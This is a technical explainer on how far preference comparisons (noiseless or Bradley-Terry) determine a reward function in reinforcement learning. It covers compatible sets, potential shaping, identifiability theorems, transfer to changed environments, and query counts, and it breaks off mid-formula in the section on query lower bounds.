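# When preference comparisons determine a reward function, and how wrong it can be when they do not

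## Rewards, preference queries and the set of rewards that fit the answers

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer what a person wants and express it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. They often learn from comparisons, in which a person looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. Developers have trained simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The person's answers almost never determine a single reward function, and usually infinitely many fit. How much these functions differ depends on which comparisons the person made and how the person's choices relate to the rewards. Sometimes the differences have no practical effect, but sometimes two functions that fit every answer equally well lead to opposite decisions.

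### States, actions and returns

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Part 1*, gives the standard vocabulary. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results as the agent acts, such as one game of chess or one attempt by a robot to cross a room.

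The reward function attaches a number to each step, usually to each pair of state and action. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory gives its return:

G(trajectory) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

Many treatments discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, rewards of 1 at steps 0, 1 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over random outcomes.

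Treating the value of a trajectory as a sum over steps is an assumption, since a person might judge whole trajectories by a rule that no sum reproduces. Without this assumption, as Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) point out in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, a learner would have to include every possible trajectory in some comparison. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ trajectories, more than a million. A reward function for the same problem has only 40 entries, even if the reward for a given state and action may change from step to step.

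### Why researchers ask for comparisons

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but can hardly demonstrate the movements of a machine with many joints and a very non-human body. Even when people can't write the reward function or demonstrate the task, they can still recognise a good result.

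Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Answers took three to five seconds on average. The researchers fitted a neural network reward function to the answers while the agent trained on the current version of that function. For simulated robot tasks they used 700 human answers per task, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. They found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them.

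According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers first used preference comparisons around 2011 to learn policies directly, then extended them in 2016 and 2017 to learn reward functions. The survey counts comparisons among the most common types of feedback.

More recent evidence suggests that language models, like people, judge more accurately when comparing than when scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports this result for two models, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, which judged descriptions of a simulated lander. Flash ranked better than Flash-Lite but scored worse, because its scores bunched at the ends of the scale: 274 descriptions received a 0 and 731 received a 9. Half of the comparisons derived from those scores were ties, compared with 2.7% when Flash ranked directly.

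*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) observes that anyone who has the rewards can work out the preferences, so preferences carry no more information than rewards and arguably less. Most obviously, a comparison doesn't show how much better one option is than the other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes actions of type A, which are always worth 1, and type B, which are worth 10 only some of the time. Suppose B is worth 10 in four cases out of ten and nothing in the other six. A then wins most of the comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average and A is worth 1.

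### From a reward to an answer

A preference query is a question about which of two options, such as two trajectories, is better. The labeller is the person or program that answers. With language models, the options are usually two replies to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on such replies. When the prompt was a question about who the South African president is, one reply was "Jacob Zuma" and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the second reply.

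Getting from an answer back to a reward requires a response model, an assumed rule that links the two. The usual general form makes the answer depend only on the difference in returns:

P(first preferred) = g(G(first) − G(second))

Drago and colleagues put two conditions on the function g. First, g must never decrease, so a larger lead in return cannot make an option less likely to win. Second, g(x) + g(−x) must equal 1, so the two options' chances of winning add up to one, swapping their positions doesn't change either option's chance, and options with equal returns each win with probability 1/2.

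Two choices of g dominate the theory. The step function equals 1 when x is positive, 1/2 when x is zero and 0 when x is negative. It gives noiseless answers: the labeller always picks the option with the higher return, whether it leads by a thousandth or by a thousand. The logistic function is

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and gives the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rate competitors from the results of their matches. A lead of 1 wins 73% of the time under this model and a lead of 3 wins 95%. Christiano and colleagues wrote the same model as exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)); dividing top and bottom by exp(G₁) turns one formula into the other. They compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts the chance of a win.

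Other functions also qualify. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right answer is obvious. This gives g(x) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which stays below 95%.

### An example with four options

A one-step problem with four options, a, b, c and d, is small enough to work through completely. The agent chooses once and the run ends, so an option's return is its reward. The true rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and any reward between 0 and 1 is permitted. (Drago and colleagues use a problem of the same size, with two states and two actions in each.) The four options form six pairs, so there are six possible queries.

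| Query | Lead of the first option | Noiseless answer | Bradley-Terry chance that the first option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.3 | a | 57% |
| a or c | 0.5 | a | 62% |
| a or d | 0.8 | a | 69% |
| b or c | 0.2 | b | 55% |
| b or d | 0.5 | b | 62% |
| c or d | 0.3 | c | 57% |

The learner sees only the labeller's answers, not the difference in reward between the options. Under Bradley-Terry, each answer is also quite unreliable. Even when comparing the best option with the worst, the labeller picks the worse one in 31% of cases, because a reward range of 0 to 1 is narrow compared with the logistic function's noise.

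### The compatible set

Let Q be the set of queries that the labeller has answered. The compatible set C(Q) contains every permitted reward function that reproduces those answers under the response model:

C(Q) = { r : P(first preferred) = g(Gᵣ(first) − Gᵣ(second)) for every query in Q }

Here Gᵣ is the return computed with r. Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations call the corresponding set the feasible set. If answers are noiseless, one answer to each query determines the left-hand side, except when there is an exact tie. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the left-hand side is a probability, which a learner could know exactly only by repeating the query infinitely many times. The definition therefore describes the best case, in which any remaining uncertainty comes only from the choice of queries.

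Adding queries never enlarges the compatible set, because each query adds a condition that a reward function must meet. So if Q is a subset of Q′, then C(Q′) is a subset of C(Q). With no queries, C contains every permitted reward function. If the response model is correct, the true reward function stays in the set however many queries the labeller answers, but a wrong model may exclude it.

Leaving ties aside, the four options in the example have 24 possible orders. If answers are noiseless, "a over b" leaves 12 of them, adding "c over d" leaves 6, and adding "b over c" leaves only the order a, b, c, d. The other three queries rule out nothing further because their answers follow from the first three.

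Those three queries form a sufficient query set, meaning that their answers leave the same compatible set as the answers to every possible query. Sufficiency depends on the response model and on the labeller's preferences. If the true order were a, c, b, d, the same three queries would not determine whether the labeller prefers a to c. The minimum number of queries in a sufficient set must be calculated separately for each response model.

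### Shifts and rescalings that leave no trace

Even with all six answers, more than one reward function fits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant k to every reward leaves all six percentages in the table unchanged, because k cancels in each comparison. For the query between a and b, the lead becomes (0.9 + k) − (0.6 + k), which is still 0.3. In a problem with several steps, adding k to every step's reward adds k to the return once per step, discounted if the returns are discounted. These additions also cancel if both trajectories have the same length. If one is longer, k is added to its return more times, and the answers change.

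If rewards can only range from 0 to 1, k can only range from −0.1 to 0.1. The reward of option a can then be anything from 0.8 to 1, but its value determines the other three rewards.

Practitioners usually remove this freedom by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have mean zero and a constant standard deviation, which they thought especially appropriate because comparisons do not determine the rewards' absolute level. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) obtains a unique best-fitting reward by treating the reward of one reference action as known. In the example, setting the reward of d to zero would give rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

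More reward functions fit the answers when the answers are noiseless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies every lead by that number but doesn't change its sign, and the step function depends only on the sign. The answers therefore stay the same under any combination of a positive rescaling and a shift. In a one-step problem, even more reward functions fit, because any four rewards in the same order give the same answers. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would produce the same six answers as the true rewards.

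Under Bradley-Terry, rescaling the rewards changes the choice probabilities. Halving the four rewards would cut the lead of a over d from 0.8 to 0.4 and its chance of winning from 69% to 60%. A noisy labeller can therefore be more informative than a perfectly consistent one, whose answers would stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain that mistakes are more frequent when two returns are close, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap between them. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on unlimited data.

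It also depends on knowing the amount of noise in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model with normally distributed noise in which each reply has an unknown average reward and an unknown standard deviation. As before, adding the same number to every average leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number. The proposed remedy is a different kind of label, which records how likely a reply is to exceed a fixed standard of quality. Labels for two different standards are enough to determine each reply's average and standard deviation. The plain Bradley-Terry formula avoids the scaling ambiguity only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

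### Equivalent for the data and equivalent for a decision

Two reward functions may count as equivalent because no answer to a preference query could distinguish them or because they lead to the same decision, and neither kind of equivalence implies the other.

Suppose the rewards of a, b, c and d were 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Option a is still the best, so anyone who only has to pick one option would make the same choice as under the true rewards, but a query comparing b and d would distinguish the two functions. Conversely, if answers are noiseless, no query can distinguish the rewards 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the true ones, but the two functions can still lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent must choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d. The coin toss is worth 0.5 on average under either function, while b is worth 0.6 under the true rewards and 0.3 under the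 alternative. The agent would therefore choose b under the true rewards and the coin toss under the alternative.

Skalse and colleagues state this in a general form. Let f(r) be the data that a reward function r would generate, and let h(r) be whatever the user wants to compute from r, for example the best policy. The data are sufficient for computing h if f(r) = f(r′) always implies h(r) = h(r′). Any remaining ambiguity about r then doesn't affect h, though it may affect other things computed from r.

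Any claim that data identify a reward function should therefore state an equivalence. A reward function is identifiable up to that equivalence if all members of the compatible set are equivalent in that sense, and only partially identifiable if they are not. With all six Bradley-Terry answers, the rewards in the example are identifiable up to a shift. With noiseless answers, they are identifiable up to their order, but only partially identifiable for the purpose of choosing between gambles. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise first finds the class of rewards that produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold despite the remaining ambiguity.

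How strict the equivalence should be depends partly on how many queries it takes. Training a policy requires a reward function that is accurate in the states that policy visits. Drago and colleagues want one that is accurate for every state and action, because it transfers better to a changed environment or a new agent, and they accept that this takes more queries.

### A distance between sets

Leaving queries out enlarges the compatible set, and it would be useful to quantify the resulting error. Comparing one learned reward function with the true one is a poor way to do this. A learner that returned 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 for the four options would be off by 0.1 on each, and no Bradley-Terry answer could have corrected it. The error would also depend on which member of the compatible set the algorithm selected. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli,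 Lazzati and Restelli (2023) list several selection rules used for learning from demonstrations, including maximum margin and maximum entropy, but they estimate the whole feasible set and postpone the selection. If the result of learning is a set, its error has to be a distance between sets. Here, it is the distance between the set that remains after the queries actually asked and the set that would remain after all of them.

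The first ingredient is a distance between two single reward functions. The sup norm, written ‖r − r′‖∞, is the largest difference between them at any state and action. For (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) it is 0.3, the difference at b. The Hausdorff distance extends this to two sets X and Y:

H(X, Y) = max { supₓ infᵧ ‖x − y‖∞ , supᵧ infₓ ‖x − y‖∞ }, with x ranging over X and y over Y

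The inner "inf" gives the distance from a point in one set to the nearest point in the other, and the outer "sup" gives the largest of these distances over all starting points. (Sup and inf are maximum and minimum, extended to limits that a set approaches without reaching.) The final value is the larger of the results from calculating this in both directions.

The Hausdorff distance between the intervals [0, 1] and [0, 3] is 2, the larger of the distances in the two directions. Every point of [0, 1] is also in [0, 3], so the distance from [0, 1] to [0, 3] is 0, even though the intervals differ. In the other direction, the point of [0, 3] farthest from [0, 1] is 3, which is 2 away from its nearest point, 1.

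Compatible sets for exact answers are nested in the same way, because removing queries can only enlarge the set. One direction of the distance is then always zero, and the other measures how far a reward function in the larger set can be from the nearest one that fits all the answers. With estimated answers the sets need not be nested, so both directions can be nonzero.

In the four-option example, suppose the labeller has not yet answered any queries and would answer according to Bradley-Terry. The remaining set contains every combination of four numbers between 0 and 1. The set after all six queries contains only the true rewards and their shifts by up to 0.1. A function that gives 0 to a and 1 to d is 0.9 too low at a and 0.9 too high at d, so any shift that reduces one error increases the other. No permitted function is further than 0.9 from the true rewards at any option, so the Hausdorff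 distance between the two sets is 0.9.

The Hausdorff distance can be zero even when the learner has not found the true reward function. Drago and colleagues describe it as the minimum worst-case error in recovering a compatible reward, which need not be the true one. After all six Bradley-Terry queries the two sets coincide and the distance is zero, yet two members can still differ by 0.2 at every option. With noiseless answers the difference can be close to 1. For example, rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 fit the same six answers as 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Someone who has to act on a single member of the set faces this error as well, and no further query can reduce it.

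## Every possible comparison answered: what still cannot be known

Suppose a labeller has answered every possible preference query, each as often as the learner needed. Skalse and colleagues worked out what the learner would then know about the reward function. More data of the same kind can't remove any ambiguity that remains. How much remains depends on whether the labeller makes random mistakes, and on whether the options are short clips, whole runs or gambles between runs.

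The environments have finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Runs never end, so a run whose task is finished stays in a terminal state, where every further reward is zero. The reward R(s, a, s′) is assigned to a transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, so it can differ between two outcomes of the same action. This matters when the environment changes.

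### Groups of reward functions

In the earlier test for sufficiency, the function f stands for a data source, and f(R) is the data that a reward function R would generate. Two reward functions belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), so each reward function is in exactly one group. Skalse and colleagues call this division into groups the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward function but can't tell its members apart. That group is the compatible set for complete data.

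What the learner needs to find, such as the best policy, is also a function of the reward, g, and has its own partition. The data suffice to find it if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), that is, if each group of f lies within one group of g. In the earlier problem with four options, noiseless answers group the reward functions by how they order a, b, c and d. This order is enough to pick one option but not to choose between gambles.

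The same test ranks data sources. If a learner could calculate one kind of data from another, the calculated data are at least as ambiguous as the original. For example, someone who knows every Bradley-Terry probability can work out the noiseless answers by checking which option wins more than half the time, so noiseless answers never carry more information than Bradley-Terry answers to the same queries. Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other does not. Combining such a pair always leaves less ambiguity than using either source alone.

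The easiest way to describe a group of indistinguishable reward functions is to list the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. For comparisons, the main changes are potential shaping, masks and rescaling.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping starts with any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state and gives zero to terminal states. The new reward is

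R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On each transition, the agent's reward falls by the potential of the state it leaves and rises by the discounted potential of the state it enters. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses an environment with three states, small enough to check by hand. From the start, s₀, the agent can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, let s₂ be terminal, and let the potential be 20 at s₁ and zero elsewhere.

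| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Step from s₀ to s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Step from s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Step from s₁ to s₂ | 2 | 2 − 20 = −18 |
| Return of the direct route | 1 | 1 |
| Return of the route through s₁ | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 18 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.8 |

Two of the three rewards have changed greatly, but both returns are the same as before. With either set of rewards, a noiseless labeller prefers the route through s₁, and a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers it 69% of the time.

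The same cancellation happens on every run, because the potential of each state along the way is added to the return on arrival and subtracted on departure. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. Shaping therefore lowers the return of a full run by Φ(s₀), the potential of its first state.

If every possible starting state has the same potential k, all returns fall by k and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping. The shift in the four-option problem was an example, with a starting potential of −k. If starting states have different potentials, comparisons between runs that start in different states can change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that whenever two distributions of trajectories differ in where they start, some potential reverses the preference between them.

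### Masks

A mask lets the reward take any value on a chosen set of transitions. One such set contains the impossible transitions, in which the next state cannot follow from the current state and action. Another contains the unreachable transitions, which never occur in a run that begins in a permitted starting state. This second set includes every impossible transition. For a robot that starts outside a locked room and can't open the door, walking through the wall is impossible, while crossing the floor inside the room is possible but unreachable.

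A fragment is a finite piece of a run, and a full trajectory is an endless run from a permitted starting state.

| Theorem | Options | Answers | Changes to the reward that alter no answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Fragments | Bradley-Terry | Masks of impossible transitions | Exact |
| 3.9 | Full trajectories | Bradley-Terry | k-initial shaping, masks of unreachable transitions | Exact |
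| 3.10 | Fragments | Noiseless | At least positive rescaling; at most any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero; masks of impossible transitions | Bounds on both sides |
| 3.11 | Full trajectories | Noiseless | At least k-initial shaping, positive rescaling, masks of unreachable transitions | Bound on one side |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over full trajectories | Noiseless | k-initial shaping, positive rescaling, masks of unreachable transitions | Exact |

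### Bradley-Terry answers

Skalse and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter β that multiplies the returns. A larger β means fewer mistakes, and β = 1 gives the formula used so far. They assume the learner knows β.

The proof of Theorem 3.8 relies on the shortest fragment of all, which contains one state and no steps and so has a return of zero. If the labeller prefers the single step (s, a, s′) to this empty fragment with probability p, then

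R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p))

With β = 1, a step that beats the empty fragment 88% of the time has a reward of about 2. Comparing every possible transition with the empty fragment determines the whole reward function, so even shaping can be detected. In the three-state example, the step to s₁ beats the step to s₂ 27% of the time under the original rewards and almost always under the shaped ones.

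This is the strongest result in the table, but it requires unusual queries. The labeller has to compare a single step with no step at all, and to judge clips that start in states the agent never reaches. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward again changes none of the comparisons, so the theorem no longer holds. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the clips have a minimum and a maximum length.

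The learner can choose one full trajectory as a reference and compare all the others with it. The same formula then gives each trajectory's return relative to the reference, but no comparison determines the reference's own return, so the learner knows all returns only up to one common constant. The rest of the proof of Theorem 3.9 shows that only shaping and masks can produce such a constant.

Suppose that the returns G and G′ under two reward functions R and R′ satisfy G − G′ = k on every full trajectory. Take a state s that the agent can reach, and some beginning of a run that gets there in n steps. The return of the whole run equals the return of this beginning plus γⁿ times the return of the rest. It follows that

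G(rest) − G′(rest) = (k − G(beginning) + G′(beginning)) / γⁿ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what happens after s, so the difference on the left is the same for every continuation from s and can be written Φ(s). Splitting off the first step of the continuation then gives R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the formula for shaping.

Labels more detailed than comparisons would hardly help. Even if a labeller reported the exact return of every full trajectory, the reward function would still be determined only up to the same masks and any shaping that gives the starting states potential zero (Theorem 3.7).

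None of this ambiguity affects the choice of policy in the same environment. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, and masked transitions never occur under any policy. If β is unknown, the answers determine only the product of β and the reward, so the reward's scale is unknown too. The ranking of policies still doesn't change.

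The theorems assume that the labeller sees the whole trajectory. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) instead considers a labeller who sees only a sequence of observations and judges by the expected return given those observations. Suppose that two trajectories look identical and the labeller considers them equally likely. Adding 5 to the return of one and subtracting 5 from the return of the other doesn't change the labeller's estimate, so every answer stays the same. In general, adding a second reward function to the first leaves every answer unchanged exactly when the second has the same expected return given any sequence of observations. Unlike shaping, such additions can change which policy is best.

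### Noiseless answers

With noiseless answers, comparing single steps reveals the order of all the rewards, and comparing each step with the empty fragment reveals whether its reward is positive, zero or negative. Any change that alters the order, or moves a reward to or from zero, therefore changes an answer. This gives the upper bound in Theorem 3.10. The lower bound is positive rescaling, which never changes a noiseless answer.

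Where an environment lies between these bounds depends on which sums of rewards the labeller can compare. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. The labeller's indifference between these fragments fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale unknown. At the other extreme, each run in the four-option problem collects a single reward and then ends, so no fragment contains two rewards to add together, and any four positive numbers in the right order fit all the answers.

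Theorem 3.11, which covers full trajectories, follows from the ranking of data sources. Noiseless answers can't provide more information than Bradley-Terry answers, so they leave at least the same shaping and masks undetermined, and they don't determine the scale either. The theorem allows for further ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues note exists in some environments. The four-option problem is an example, since every reward function that puts the options in the right order fits the answers, even if it isn't a shift or rescaling of the true one.

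They also write that it isn't clear whether any environment exists in which rescaling is the only change that keeps the order of the rewards, keeps zero at zero and leaves all these answers the same. A simple example shows that one does. Let there be one state, three actions worth 1, x and 0, with x between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. Receiving x now and nothing afterwards has a return of x. Receiving nothing now, 1 at the next step and nothing afterwards has a return of 0.9. The labeller's choice between these two runs reveals whether x is above or below 0.9. Runs that begin with 0 and continue with a suitable pattern of 0s and 1s can have any return from 0 to 9, so once the other two rewards are fixed at 1 and 0, comparisons with all of these runs determine the exact value of x. There is still no general rule that gives the exact remaining ambiguity for every environment.

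### Why the order is too little when outcomes are random

Suppose a run ends as soon as the agent receives one of three outcomes, worth 1, x and 0. At the start, the agent can take a safe action, which always leads to x, or a risky action, which leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the safe action is better if x is above 0.5 and worse if it is below. A noiseless labeller who compares the three possible runs reveals only that 1 beats x and x beats 0. These answers are the same for x = 0.6, where the safe action is best, and for x = 0.3, where the risky one is. By the test for sufficiency, complete noiseless data don't suffice to find the best policy here.

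*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses the same gamble to introduce utility theory. The problem disappears if the environment has no randomness, because each policy then produces one trajectory from each starting state, and the best policy produces the highest-ranked trajectory.

Bradley-Terry answers reveal the missing quantity through the labeller's mistakes. With β = 1, the percentages are:

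| | x = 0.6 | x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats x | 60% | 67% |
| x beats 0 | 65% | 57% |

When x is 0.6, it is closer to 1 than to 0, so the labeller confuses it with 1 more often than with 0. We can tell whether x is better than an even gamble between 0 and 1 without knowing the exact formula for the labeller's choices. Under any response model in which a larger difference in reward always makes the better option more likely to win, x is above the halfway point exactly when x beats 0 more often than 1 beats x.

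Finding the numerical value of x does require the exact formula, and a wrong one distorts the result. Suppose the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. A learner who applies the plain Bradley-Terry formula would estimate leads of 1, 3 and 6 as 0.89, 2.28 and 2.90. The largest leads shrink the most, so an outcome far better than the rest looks only moderately better, and a gamble on it looks less attractive than it is. Even complete data can't correct this error as long as the learner uses the plain formula.

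### Comparing lotteries

The labeller can also compare lotteries directly, meaning probability distributions over full trajectories. In Theorem 3.12, the labeller always picks the lottery with the higher expected return. The answers involve no noise, but they still reveal how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the labeller chooses between a certain return of x and a lottery that returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If x is 0.6, the labeller prefers the certain return at p = 0.5 and the lottery at p = 0.7. The labeller is indifferent exactly when p = x.

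Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct a utility function by giving the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. Every other outcome gets the value p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem guarantees that this works for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences must cover every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and change continuously with the probabilities, and mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion must not affect which is better. The resulting utilities are unique except for a positive rescaling and a shift.

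Skalse and colleagues apply this theorem to returns. Shifting all returns corresponds to k-initial shaping, and rescaling them corresponds to rescaling the rewards, so Theorem 3.12 is exact. These answers are always enough to find the best policy in the same environment, because each policy is a lottery over trajectories.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a closely related result for comparisons of whole policies. If two utility functions rank all policies alike, a strictly increasing function converts one into the other. When someone follows one policy with probability λ and another otherwise, both utility functions give the mixture the weighted average of the two policies' utilities. The converting function must preserve all such averages, so it must be a straight line, and the two utility functions can differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling.

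All of this assumes that the labeller judges gambles by their expected return. Skalse and Abate point out that people are typically averse to risk and give losses more weight than gains. If we ask about lotteries, we no longer need to know the pattern of the labeller's mistakes, but we have to assume something about how people treat probabilities.

### When the environment changes

A learner may want to use a reward function in an environment other than the one that produced the data, for example by training a robot in simulation and then deploying it. Theorem 4.2 concerns changes in how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It applies to data that reveal only each action's average reward over the possible next states. Demonstrations are the main example, since a person who plans using average rewards acts the same way however the reward is spread over the next states, as long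 as the average stays the same.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a grid. During training the ground is slippery, and the action "right" moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The action's average reward is 1 if every move earns 1, and also if moving straight right earns −1 and each diagonal move earns 2. Demonstrations on the slippery grid therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions. On dry ground, where "right" always moves the agent straight right, the action earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

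The theorem extends this to any environment. For any choice of target values, one for each state and action, some reward function has the same averages as the true one under the old probabilities, but its averages under the new probabilities equal the target values at every state and action where the two differ. The proof solves two linear equations for each such state and action, one for each average. They always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

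The change in probabilities can be arbitrarily small, but the rewards must then be large. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to either of two states, with rewards of −9 and 11, so its average reward is 1. If the probability of the first state rises to 60%, the average falls to −1. If it rises only to 51%, the rewards must be −99 and 101 for the average to fall from 1 to −1. When rewards have a fixed range, a small change in the probabilities can therefore cause only a small error in an action's average reward.

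The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because such a reward can't be spread over different outcomes. Even then, a reward learned from demonstrations can be wrong when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate note that combining shaping with averaging over next states can give a reward that depends only on the state and action. This changes the reward by an amount that depends on the old probabilities, so the change needn't cancel under new ones.

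A reward function learned from Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories still ranks policies correctly when only the transition probabilities change, provided that the new environment allows no transition that was unreachable before. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a new environment, but by their own results, Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply to Bradley-Terry comparisons, because the labeller sees which next state occurred. On the slippery grid, for example, the labeller could compare a straight move with a diagonal one. The formula for shaping doesn't contain the transition probabilities either.

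Comparisons fail to transfer in other ways. If the locked room opens, the rewards inside it could be anything. Noiseless answers that were enough in a predictable environment may not be in a random one, as the gamble between 1 and 0 illustrates. Changing the discount factor can also give the original and shaped rewards different best policies, because the potentials no longer cancel. In the three-state example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the route through s₁ worth 1.9 under the original rewards but 18 − 0.95 × 18 = 0.9 under the shaped ones. The direct route is still worth 1, so it is now the better route under the shaped rewards only.

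### What later work has settled

Besides the missing rule for noiseless trajectories and the question of clip length, Skalse and colleagues list three limits of their analysis. It covers the case of unlimited data, whereas real datasets are finite and often small. It assumes that the labeller follows the response model exactly, which real people are unlikely to do. And it doesn't establish which reward functions rank all policies in the same order, rather than just agreeing on the best one.

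Skalse and Abate have since answered the last question by showing that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when shaping, positive rescaling and a redistribution of reward over next states can turn one into the other. They also examine wrong response models, but for demonstrations rather than comparisons, and they mention trajectory comparisons mainly to illustrate their definitions. Skalse's thesis, also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has chapters on policies, distances between rewards and transfer, but none on trajectory comparisons.

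*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the exact results for demonstrations to continuous states and actions. In that setting, demonstrations determine the reward except for shaping and changes on events of probability zero. For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Theorem 3.11 still appears to be the best general result.

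## Noiseless answers in a small finite environment: how many queries, and the cost of leaving one out

Nobody can ask every possible query, so it matters how few would give the same information. Drago and colleagues study this for a finite environment with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, which they call stages. The reward may change from stage to stage, returns are undiscounted, and in the first half of their analysis the labeller answers without noise. A trajectory takes one of the SA state-action pairs at each stage, so there are (SA)ᴴ trajectories. The learner may show the labeller any of them, even sequences that the environment could never produce. Drago and colleagues list this freedom as a limitation, because generating trajectories in a real environment also takes resources.

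### Minimal and minimum query sets

Many queries provide the same information. Suppose two trajectories differ only at the third stage. The shared steps add the same amount to both returns, so the answer depends only on the two options at the third stage, and the learner could swap in any other shared steps without changing it. Drago and colleagues write each trajectory as a list of HSA zeros and ones, with a one for every option it uses. Subtracting one list from the other gives the query vector, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. Two queries with the same vector are equivalent, so the learner needs to ask only one of them.

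A query set is sufficient if it gives the same information as asking every query. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one query makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer queries. Every minimum set is therefore minimal.

For the four options, comparing a with b, b with c and c with d is the smallest sufficient set of comparisons. Every sufficient set must contain all three, because each compares two neighbours in the order. If the labeller never compares b with c, for example, swapping b and c in the order changes none of the other answers, because a is above both and d is below both.

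The learner can identify this set only in hindsight, because it must know the order to know which options are neighbours. The practical question is how many queries it needs when it starts without knowing the order.

### Choosing queries in advance or one at a time

If the learner must choose all its queries before seeing any answers, it has to compare every pair of options at every stage. Any pair it leaves out might turn out to be neighbours, and then two orders would fit all the answers. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using $t$-Comparators* (2024) describes this argument as probably well-known folklore in the study of sorting. There are SA(SA − 1)/2 pairs at each stage, so Theorem 4.1 of Drago and colleagues gives a lower bound of

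H · SA(SA − 1)/2 queries.

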